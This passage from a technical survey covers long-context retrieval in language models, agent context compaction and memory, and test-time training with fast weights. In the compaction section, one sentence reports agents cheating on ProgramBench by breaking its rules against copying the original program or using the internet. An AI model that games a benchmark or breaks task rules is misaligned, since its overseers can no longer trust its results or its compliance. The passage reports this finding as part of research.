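The output lengths are averages over this and three similar tasks. Yu and colleagues estimate that finding $n$ matching items among $N$ takes $N + (n^2+n)/2$ steps, one to check each item and the rest to rewrite a growing list of matches. For 20 matches among 100 items, that is 310 steps. With so few items, though, this tests workload more than distance. Yu and colleagues also note that the method becomes very slow for long inputs.

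The proof and the experiment are compatible because Bansal and colleagues state an exception to the proof. Thinking can help once some token the model writes gives the relevant passage a substantial share of attention. Each new token has its own query, so after the model writes "item 41: no", its next query can look for item 42, which is much easier to match than "the key whose number is in range".

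In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 records through a text and asked models to count them. A model answering directly spread its attention over all the records at once. A thinking model listed them, and just before it wrote each item, certain attention heads focused mainly on the next record. Switching off those heads in Qwen3-8B raised its failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads.

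When they also erased the model's internal representations of the original records after it had written its list, Qwen3-8B still gave the right count 97% of the time. When they erased the representations of the list instead, it was right only 1% of the time. By then the model was using its list, so the distance to the records no longer mattered.

Model size also matters. Averaging the six categories of LongBench v2 in Bansal and colleagues' own results shows thinking helping more as Qwen3 models grow:

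| Parameters | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.4% | 26.5% | 1.1 points |
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 33.5% | 6.5 points |
| 8 billion | 32.3% | 42.3% | 10.0 points |
| 32 billion | 39.6% | 54.2% | 14.6 points |

The commercial models that score close to 100% on needle tests are presumably far larger than any of these, and their developers train them heavily to reason. Training seems to matter apart from size. Shan and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on a counting task, with written lists in the training data of only one. That network counted correctly 95% of the time and developed attention heads that picked out one target after another, while the other levelled off at 21%.

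A long reasoning trace doesn't help if the model fails to retrieve the relevant passage. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models that had to solve a maths problem to learn which key to look up retrieved the value less accurately than when they were given the key directly, at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, even though their maths stayed accurate. The suggested explanation is that the models' own reasoning text distracted them. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark of long-context tasks, reports that larger thinking budgets are not enough to solve it and that many models ran out of tokens before answering.

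Models may also reason less when the input is long. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put olympiad maths problems after a long stretch of Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% fewer reasoning tokens than it did for the same problems alone, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The lost reasoning was mostly checking after a first answer, which is the kind of work that would catch a missed passage.

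The benefit of thinking still fades as the input grows. Each step of a written search is itself a retrieval that can miss. The misses compound over a long list, and a longer input makes each one more likely. When counting five records with thinking, the small model Gemma-4-E4B scored 100% in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 43% in one of 20,000, where the larger Gemma-4-26B still scored 93%. Larger models seem to start declining at longer inputs, and the strongest may not decline until beyond the million tokens that current needle tests cover.

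## Evidence from long agent sessions, and memory kept outside the model

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. At each step the model writes some reasoning and a tool request. Software called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model rereads the whole context before its next step. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of coding problems, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total presumably counts the history again each time the model reads it.

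In most of the tests described so far, someone else wrote the input and the facts in it were fixed. An agent's context consists largely of its own work, including its mistakes. At step 90 it often needs something it worked out at step 80, and if that was wrong, recalling it perfectly only repeats the error.

### Number of steps or length of text

A long session contains more steps and more text than a short one, and either could cause failures. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two effects using 10,664 runs of nine models, most of them from 2024. Three of the four tasks gave the model 2 to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances, and asked for the result. Each set of operations appeared in three forms.

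| What the model saw | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of operations | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per turn, full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| One operation per turn, shortened history | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| All operations in a single prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than length, causes the failures. But the shortened history also left out text that the model may have needed, so the comparison shows that forgetting hurts performance but doesn't rule out an effect of length. None of the three forms adds text without adding operations. Thirty-two short operations also make a short input, probably too short for much of it to count as distant context.

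The study is better evidence that errors accumulate. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and a model that made an error rarely recovered. In the fourth task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by making tool calls, each of which revealed the next link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 runs. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are unreliable. They put success at 42% for eight steps, given an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

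In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) ran a pilot that added text without adding steps. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, 100 arithmetic problems of six operations each. Before each problem, they put up to 63,000 tokens of prose without digits, presented as earlier material from the session. Each prompt began with an instruction to end the response with a line giving the answer in a fixed format. The model attempted each problem twice at each length, for 1,000 calls in all.

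| Input tokens | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

At the longest length, the model left out the answer line 51 times, and in 47 of those cases its number was right. The difference between the columns makes sense because the problem came last, so the arithmetic needed nothing from far back, while the format instruction was as far back as possible. Therefore, only the missing answer lines are evidence about the use of distant context. Anchan and Sen predict that repeating the instruction next to the problem would fix the omissions, but they did not test this.

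The pilot is very small, covering one model at a low reasoning setting, one kind of problem and 200 calls per length. A rise or fall of about four points in the arithmetic failure rate could have gone undetected.

### When each step depends on earlier ones

Anchan and Sen then gave the same model a task closer to real agent work, in which it tracked an account's running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Each transaction added about 400 tokens. Some referred to an earlier transaction without repeating the amount, for example by releasing a hold placed 3 to 12 steps before, so the model had to find the amount in its history. In one version, a single agent kept the whole history. In the other, a fresh agent took over every five transactions, starting from a short note that the previous agent had written.

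| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, fresh agents with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Growing distance cannot explain the rise, because the amount the agent needed was never more than about 4,800 tokens back. The number of steps does not explain it either, because fresh agents late in the ledger did the same kind of step and failed on only about 3% of those that did not depend on the balance. The single agent's history did accumulate similar transactions, which is the kind of text that competes for attention.

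Errors spread from step to step in transactions that charged a percentage of the balance. After the fiftieth transaction, the fresh agents got 3 of 55 such charges wrong when the incoming balance was right, and 283 of 340 wrong when the incoming balance was wrong.

This seems to contradict Mittal, who found that less history made things worse. The likely reason for the difference is that Anchan and Sen told each agent to pass on a note with the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which is all that the next agent could need. Shortening the history helps if the short version keeps what later steps require, but nobody knows what that is in most real work, as the researchers did in this task.

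A search agent's own history can hurt it in another way. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models on hard questions that can take dozens of searches. As the runs grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered an answer they described as uncertain, long before their windows of 200,000 tokens or more were full. Hard questions also produce long runs, so this trend alone is weak evidence that the history caused the failures. But among runs of similar length, these failures were generally more common when more of the steps had been dead ends. Prompting the models to continue made almost no difference, changing GLM-4.7's rate of these failures on one benchmark from 58.2% to 57.8%.

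Replacing the history with a summary did change the behaviour. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.5-397B answered 35.0% of questions correctly with its full history and 45.0% when it summarised at 64,000 tokens. It made about twice as many tool calls with summaries. Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut the share of runs that ended with the model giving up or expressing uncertainty from 20.2% to 2.4%, but the share that ended without an answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%, and accuracy barely changed. Xia and colleagues therefore treat summaries as a way to make the model search longer.

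### Compaction and what it loses

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents handle a full context window by compaction. When the context reaches a threshold, usually 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. The paper also reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. Having lost the history altogether, the agents repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

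Working summaries lose less, and what they lose often doesn't affect benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks of long tasks, including ProgramBench. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models that compacted most often did so 15 to 28 times per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, did about equally well at every threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers. These comparisons use a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each.

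ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. Salle and colleagues found that on average about one of these three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule cannot come back. Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not start it.

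In 44 real coding sessions, users had set 269 constraints, and the next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can recover what to build by looking at its own code, but if a user says in passing not to touch the payment module, that instruction may exist only in the conversation.

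Keeping the full history in the window would preserve such an instruction but would not ensure that the model follows it. In the padding pilot, the format instruction was still in the window each time gpt-oss-20b ignored it.

### Notes, files and search

When a history is summarized, what to keep must be chosen before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) contrasts this with keeping the full history outside the window and searching it later, when the agent knows what it is looking for. OpenAI introduced a version of the second approach for Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for requirements or test results that its notes missed. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, describes the feature as a limit on the active context,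 the saved notes and history, and a command that opens a fresh window. The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, and OpenAI published no scores comparing Astra with and without it.

The only controlled test of a similar idea found no gain. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where it was. On PaperBench, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In these tasks, most of the agent's progress is already on disk, so the saved history added little. It might help more in sessions where users keep giving new instructions.

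Files can also carry information between sessions. Codex can store a user's preferences and a project's conventions from earlier conversations, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other documentation stored with the code. The agent can then reread those rules even after a bad summary.

### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the input out of the model's context window. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to inspect pieces of the text, and the code can call a language model on any piece. Long printouts are cut short, so the model has to keep its results in variables. To find the most common complaint in a year of customer emails, for example, the model could write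 a loop that has a second model label each email by complaint, then count the labels with ordinary code. No single call would need to read more than one email.

The table shows results with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Coding agent with the text in files | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
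| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| *Oolong*, one category | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Variant of *Oolong* that compares pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents do not fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. A coding agent that searched files did as well as the recursive model on those questions, so recursion mattered little. Recursion made the biggest difference on the pairs task, where nearly every pair of entries counts and a summary loses information needed for the answer. That task is 32,000 tokens long, and its difficulty comes much more from the amount of work required than from how far away the relevant text is.

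Only the *Oolong* row compares the methods on a long input that always fits in GPT-5's window. The 12-point gain there is about six of the 50 questions, at three times the average cost. Part of the gain may come from counting with code, which would help even a model that read every line perfectly.

Later tests were less favourable. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method on two other models, with 20 questions per condition and a single run. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 100% to 85% with the method, and its time per question rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. On *Oolong* inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1 on the same inputs, but this may overstate the benefit, because Wang's notes attribute a score of zero in an early run to answers in the wrong format. *Context Language Models* (2026)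 found that ordinary summaries beat recursive language models on research questions of the same kind, using Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

These scores measure a model and its harness together. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) kept GPT-5 fixed and raised its score on a synthetic version of *Oolong* from 71.75% to 81.36% by letting it write scripts that launch further agents. Some of those inputs ran to 4 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work recursively on MRCR with two needles and 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to eight needles and a million tokens. A high score from such a system is evidence that the model can write a good search, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model reads a million tokens in its window.

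### Why developers keep memory outside the window

All these designs may exist because sessions outgrow any window, rather than because models use their windows badly. OpenAI built notes and search for a model that scores 96.3 on MRCR near a million tokens, and it offers them for when the window fills.

Cost is another reason. If a task starts with $c_0$ tokens and each of $L$ steps adds $k$, an agent that rereads its history at every step reads

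$$L\,c_0 + k\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For the 100-transaction ledgers, with $c_0 = 197$ and $k = 398$, that comes to about 2.0 million tokens, which matches what Anchan and Sen measured. The fresh agents read 0.2 million. Stored keys and values make rereading cheaper, but long requests can carry a surcharge. According to the blog post *unlock codex 1m context*, once a request to GPT-5.6 Sol passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request and charges 1.5 times as much for output. A developer with a model that read its window perfectly would still have good reason to compact.

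Only comparisons in which the full history fits and cost plays no part can therefore show how well models read it. In one such comparison, the ledger task, a fresh context clearly did better, but the model had 20 billion parameters and ran on a low reasoning setting. For stronger models, the best evidence is that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did equally well whether they compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Either they could not use the extra text, or they did not need it because most of what mattered was on disk. Salle and colleagues suggest testing sessions in which users' instructions change over time and the agent cannot recover them from its files. If a model with its full history followed more of those instructions than one with a summary, that would show it was using distant context.

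## How test-time training stores the input in weights

Test-time training stores what the model has read in its weights, rather than in notes and files, as agents do. It updates the weights by gradient descent, the same procedure that gave the model its general knowledge. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Each step moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss.

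Ordinary training takes these steps on a huge collection of text, and test-time training also takes them on the input. Tandon and colleagues introduce their version, TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training), with a toy model.

### A model that sees one token at a time

A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). The MLP layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each token separately, so only attention carries information between tokens.

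Tandon and colleagues removed the attention from a two-block Transformer. The remaining model can predict the next token only from the current one. After "Ms", it predicts the surnames that most often followed "Ms" in its training data, regardless of what appeared a line earlier in the document.

Now suppose the model trains as it reads. It predicts token 2 from token 1 with its starting weights, compares the prediction with the actual token 2, and takes a gradient step on the error. It then predicts token 3 from token 2 with the changed weights, and so on through the text:

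$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1};\, W), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

$W_0$ are the starting weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The prediction of token 3 now depends on token 1, although the model's input contains only token 2. The model predicts each token before training on it, so $\ell_t$ also fairly measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

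To see what one step stores, take a single matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Its gradient is $g\,x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the direction in which a change of the output would raise the loss fastest. After the step, a later input $x'$ gives

$$(W - \eta\, g\, x^{\top})\,x' = Wx' - \eta\,(x \cdot x')\,g.$$

The last term corrects the earlier error and grows with the similarity between $x'$ and $x$. After reading "Ms Okafor", the model gives "Okafor" a higher probability the next time "Ms" appears, and probably a somewhat higher one after "Mrs", which has a similar vector. The weights contain the sum of many such corrections in one matrix, not a copy of the text.

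### Dynamic evaluation

Researchers called this procedure dynamic evaluation long before Tandon and colleagues used it. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues credit it to Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2010. Krause's group split the test text into segments of five words and took one gradient step on the loss after predicting each segment. With each update, they also pulled the weights slightly back towards their trained values, so old updates faded. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), the updates carry over from one document to the next, so a model trained on text from before 2018 can adapt to newer documents.

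Two later papers applied dynamic evaluation to Transformers. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) lists its effect on Transformer-XL, a 2019 model. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tried it on current open models, with one gradient step every 128 tokens and attention limited to the last 2,000 tokens. The table shows Saka's losses converted to perplexity.

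| Model | Test text | Perplexity, fixed weights | Perplexity, updated weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Wikipedia | 103.4 | 59.8 | −42% |
| Stronger LSTM | Wikipedia | 66.1 | 44.3 | −33% |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 18.1 | 16.4 | −9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 books | 22.0 | 18.6 | −16% |

These gains are not small, but they don't show that the weights store the text. In Saka's runs, the loss was already lower in the first tenth of a book, before there was much text to store. Letting the fixed model attend to 32,000 tokens instead of 2,000 lowered its loss by only 0.002, while updating the weights lowered it by 0.171. On eight benchmarks, cutting the document to its last 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 6 to 50 points, and first updating the weights on the whole document recovered none of that accuracy. Saka concludes that the model adapts to a document's style and vocabulary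 but does not retrieve facts from it.

In the toy model, where the weights are the only memory, dynamic evaluation gave only a slightly lower loss than making no updates. The update rule is the one given above, so the problem has to lie in the weights that the updates start from.

### Training the starting weights for the updates

Ordinary training chooses weights that predict well as they stand. A model that updates its weights needs weights that predict well after the updates. The two objectives are

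$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{E2E}}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

and they differ only in the weights at which they measure the loss. The first scores every token with the starting weights, and the second scores each token with the weights that the model will have when it gets there.

The best starting weights can be quite different in the two cases. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and its loss is $2(w-1)^2$ on documents of kind A and $0.5(w+1)^2$ on documents of kind B. The model reads one passage, takes one gradient step with $\eta = 0.25$, and then predicts a second passage of the same kind.

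| Starting weight | Average loss without the update | Average loss after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (best without updates) | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| −1 (best with one update) | 4.0 | 0 |

The loss on kind A is so steep that a single step takes the weight to exactly 1 from any starting value. The starting weight can therefore be −1, the best value for kind B. Ordinary training would never produce −1, because without the test-time step the loss there is five times as high as at 0.6.

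Finding such a starting point requires a second training procedure wrapped around the first. The inner loop is the series of weight updates that the model makes while it reads one text. The outer loop runs during training. It lets the inner loop read a training text, measures the loss along the way, and changes the starting weights so that the loss would have been lower. With one update in between, the chain rule gives

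$$\frac{d}{dW_0}\,\ell_2(W_1) = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \ell_1(W_0)\big)\,\nabla \ell_2(W_1).$$

$W_1$ already contains a gradient, so differentiating it produces $\nabla^2 \ell_1$, the gradient of a gradient, which measures how much the update would change if the starting weights changed. In the one-weight example, the factor in brackets is $1 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0$ for kind A and $1 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$ for kind B. The outer loop therefore learns only from kind B, because the update already repairs kind A.

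A longer text needs more updates. Each one adds another such factor, and the outer loop has to work back through all of them. Standard software can do this, but slowly. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a widely used fast implementation of attention doesn't support gradients of gradients, which is why training on 8,000-token texts took 3.4 times as long as usual.

With starting weights from the outer loop, the toy model predicted almost as well as a Transformer with full attention, and its loss kept falling as it read further into the text. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, and both models were tiny.

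Clark and colleagues had measured the same effect on a larger model. They added one small layer on top of a Transformer with 121 million parameters and updated only that layer. Perplexity was 25.1 without the layer, 24.1 when the layer's weights changed only at test time, and 22.4 when training had prepared them for the changes. Preparation accounted for 1.7 of the 2.7 points gained, and the single layer did as well as dynamic evaluation of the entire model. They also warn that in early experiments the benefit shrank as models grew.

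### The full design

Two problems stop the toy method from working on a large model. Updating the weights after every token leaves the hardware idle, because each step needs the result of the one before. The gradient from a single odd token can also be large enough to push the weights far from useful values. TTT-E2E therefore takes one step per batch of 1,024 tokens, using the batch's average gradient. That makes 128 updates for a 128K-token input and nearly a thousand for a million tokens.

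The weights don't change within a batch, so a model without attention has no memory of the text since the last update. In the toy model with batches of 16 tokens, the loss rose within each batch and fell again after each update. Tandon and colleagues solve this by restoring attention with a sliding window of 8,192 tokens. The window has to be at least as long as a batch, so that the model can still look up text that the weights have not yet absorbed. Theirs is eight times as long as their 1,024-token batches, so each token stays visible for at least 7,000 tokens after the update that includes it. A longer window lowered the loss, and a shorter one saved little time. Larger batches made predictions clearly worse, while smaller ones were unstable and used the hardware poorly.

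The updates change only the MLP layers, because the outer loop became unstable when Tandon and colleagues also updated attention and the other parts in the inner loop. They update only the last quarter of the blocks so that the gradient passes back through only that part of the network. In their tests, a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters fell behind full attention as texts grew longer when they updated one or three layers, but kept pace when they updated six. Updating twelve layers did no better than updating six.

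Training on a new text can also damage what a model learned earlier, so each updated block has a second MLP layer that stays fixed at test time. To keep the total number of parameters the same, Tandon and colleagues made the MLP layers narrower throughout the network. They caution that updating only MLP layers, updating only the last quarter of the blocks, and adding the second MLP layer may suit their experiments better than others. The changes to the architecture have little effect by themselves. With the updates switched off, the loss was 2.825, compared with 2.827 for the standard Transformer.

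In the 760-million-parameter model, the weights that change, called fast weights, hold 88 million numbers however long the input is. A key-value cache for that model would need about 74,000 numbers per token if every layer stored a full-width key and value, so the fast weights are the same size as a cache for about 1,200 tokens. The cache for the 8,192-token window is about seven times the size of the fast weights, and a full cache for 128,000 tokens would be about 110 times their size.

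The method in outline is:

```
read(text, W):
    for each batch of 1,024 tokens in text:
        predict each token in the batch, using weights W
            and attention to at most the last 8,192 tokens
        loss = average of -log(probability given to the actual token)
        W = W - rate * (gradient of loss with respect to W)
    return W and the average loss over all batches

outer loop, during training:
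    for each training text:
        W, loss = read(text, W0)
        adjust W0 and all the other weights to lower loss,
            working back through every update of W

inner loop, in use:
    W, loss = read(prompt, W0)
    write the answer with W,
        and update W after every 1,024 new tokens
```

The model starts from $W_0$ for each new text, so one user's document does not affect the next user's answers. However, the service must keep a separate copy of the changing weights for each session.

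The last line of the outline means the model also trains on its own output. If the prompt ends exactly at the end of a batch, an answer of 500 tokens triggers no update, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning triggers nine. Updates don't distinguish correct text from mistakes, so a mistake in the reasoning would become slightly more likely to recur. That could matter in long agent sessions, where errors already spread from step to step. Tandon and colleagues tested generation only on 8,000-token continuations of books, with models that had no training in following instructions or reasoning. They suggest that a model might one day train on a filtered or rephrased version of its text.

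### Fast weights and linear attention

Weights that change with the input are called fast weights, and those set by ordinary training are called slow weights. Tandon and colleagues trace the idea of fast weights to the 1980s, when Jerome Feldman, Christoph von der Malsburg, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut wrote about networks whose connections change quickly. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system in which a slow network learns to write the fast weights of another network. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) adds a matrix of fast weights to a recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs. At each step the network shrinks this matrix by a fixed factor and adds a new pattern to it.

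Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a form of attention does the same thing. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the output for a query $q$ is a plain sum, and the terms can be regrouped:

$$o = \sum_{j} (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j} v_j\, k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q = M q$$

For each token, the model adds $v_j k_j^{\top}$ to a single matrix $M$ and can then discard the token, so the memory never grows. This update is an outer product, like the gradient step in the toy model, with the value in place of the error and the key in place of the input.

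The drawback is that stored items mix. Suppose the model stores the value 10 under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 20 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so a query equal to the first key returns $10 + 0.6 \times 20 = 22$ instead of 10. Schlag and colleagues reduce the problem with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for a key and adds only the difference:

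$$M \leftarrow M + (v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

The second item's key already returns 6 before the item is stored, so the rule adds 14 instead of 20. The second key then returns exactly 20, and the first returns 18.4, which is still wrong but by less. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) presents both update rules as cases in which a slow network programs fast weights. A model built on the delta rule is called a DeltaNet, and a Gated DeltaNet can also erase part of its memory.

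This may explain another of Saka's results. Dynamic evaluation lowered the loss by 5% to 8% on three models with ordinary attention, but by less than 1% on two models that use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks. Saka's explanation is that the Gated DeltaNet layers already adapt to the text, which leaves little for a gradient step to add. The models also come from different releases, so the difference in attention layers may not be the only cause.

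### Learning to predict a value from a key

The delta rule is itself a gradient step. Take a layer whose memory is a matrix $W$, and let its loss be the squared error in predicting a token's value from its key:

$$\ell(W) = \lVert Wk - v\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla \ell(W) = 2\,(Wk - v)\,k^{\top}$$

A gradient step at the current $W$ with $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ adds $(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$ to $W$, which is the delta rule. If the model instead takes every token's gradient of the same loss at the starting point $W_0 = 0$, the $Wk$ term is zero and each token adds $v\,k^{\top}$, which is linear attention.

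Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proved the second equivalence and turned the general idea into a replacement for attention, the TTT layer. Each token $x_t$ supplies a key, a value and a query through three matrices, $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$. The layer contains a small model $f$ with weights $W$. It takes a gradient step so that $f$ predicts the value from the key, and then applies the updated $f$ to the query:

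$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t;\, W) - \theta_V x_t\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = f(\theta_Q x_t;\, W_t)$$

Tandon and colleagues call this approach key-value binding. The inner loop changes only $W$. The outer loop trains the three matrices with the rest of the network on next-token loss. This training determines what each layer stores and how the layer retrieves it.

The model $f$ can be a matrix or an MLP. Sun, Li and colleagues also showed that ordinary attention fits the same scheme. In that case, the learner has no weights. It stores all its training examples in the key-value cache and predicts by averaging the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

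On short texts, a 125-million-parameter model equivalent to linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23, and the full TTT layer with a matrix for $f$ lowered it to 11.09. The largest single improvement, 1.70, came from updating the memory every 16 tokens instead of computing every gradient at the starting weights. This lets later updates take account of earlier ones, as the delta rule does.

### Titans and Nested Learning

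Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same key-value loss with an MLP as the memory and a more elaborate update:

$$W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\, u_{t-1} - \gamma_t\, g_t$$

Here $W$ holds the memory's weights, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at token $t$. The paper calls this gradient "surprise", since it is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly. The step $u_t$ carries over part of the previous step's surprise, a technique known in optimisation as momentum. Without it, the gradient can shrink quickly after a surprising moment, and the memory would store little of what comes next. The factor $\alpha_t$ makes the memory fade. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.001 at every token, half of a stored item would be gone after about 700 tokens. But the network computes $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ from each token, so it can learn to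 keep everything through one passage and clear the memory when the subject changes.

*Titans* combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text in three ways. In the first, the model retrieves from the memory and places the result before the current segment, so that attention can use it like ordinary text. In the second, the memory and attention run in parallel and a gate mixes their outputs. In the third, the memory is a layer before the attention layer. All three designs also start the sequence with a few trained vectors that are the same for every input. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that the original paper's results were difficult to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

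*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a model by how often they change. In an ordinary Transformer, the attention memory changes with every token and the MLP layers never change after training. The paper proposes a series of MLP layers that update at different intervals, so that the frequently updated ones adapt and forget quickly while the others retain information for longer. TTT-E2E fits this description, with three rates of change. Its attention cache changes at every token, the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change every 1,024 tokens, and the rest of the network is fixed.

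### Does a key-value memory really memorise?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute the usual account of these layers, in which the gradient steps store pairs of keys and values and a query retrieves them. They trained a language model from scratch with the sign of every inner-loop update reversed, so that each step made the memory worse at predicting values. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. Perplexity was 16.18 when they used the key in place of the query. They also found that extra inner-loop steps improved the fit between keys and values but made the model's predictions worse.

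The result with the reversed sign is less surprising than it seems, because a reversed update adds $-v\,k^{\top}$ instead of $v\,k^{\top}$, and the outer loop can compensate by learning values with the opposite sign. The result with extra steps is weaker evidence against retrieval, because the outer loop prepared the network for a particular number of steps, and a different number brings back the mismatch that limits dynamic evaluation. The result with the key in place of the query is harder to reconcile with retrieval, since a memory that works by lookup should perform worse when it is given the wrong search term.

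Liu, Elflein and colleagues also prove that a layer of this kind can be written as linear attention even when its memory is an MLP and its updates use momentum:

$$o_t = \hat{q}_t\Big(S_0 + \sum_{i \le t} \hat{k}_i^{\top}\,\hat{v}_i\Big)$$

Unlike the plain projections in ordinary linear attention, $\hat{k}_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ depend on the state of the memory when token $i$ arrived, and therefore on everything the model read before it. The formula can therefore express more than linear attention, although it has the same form. In practice, the extra capacity improved perplexity by only about 0.87 points over a plain linear-attention version.

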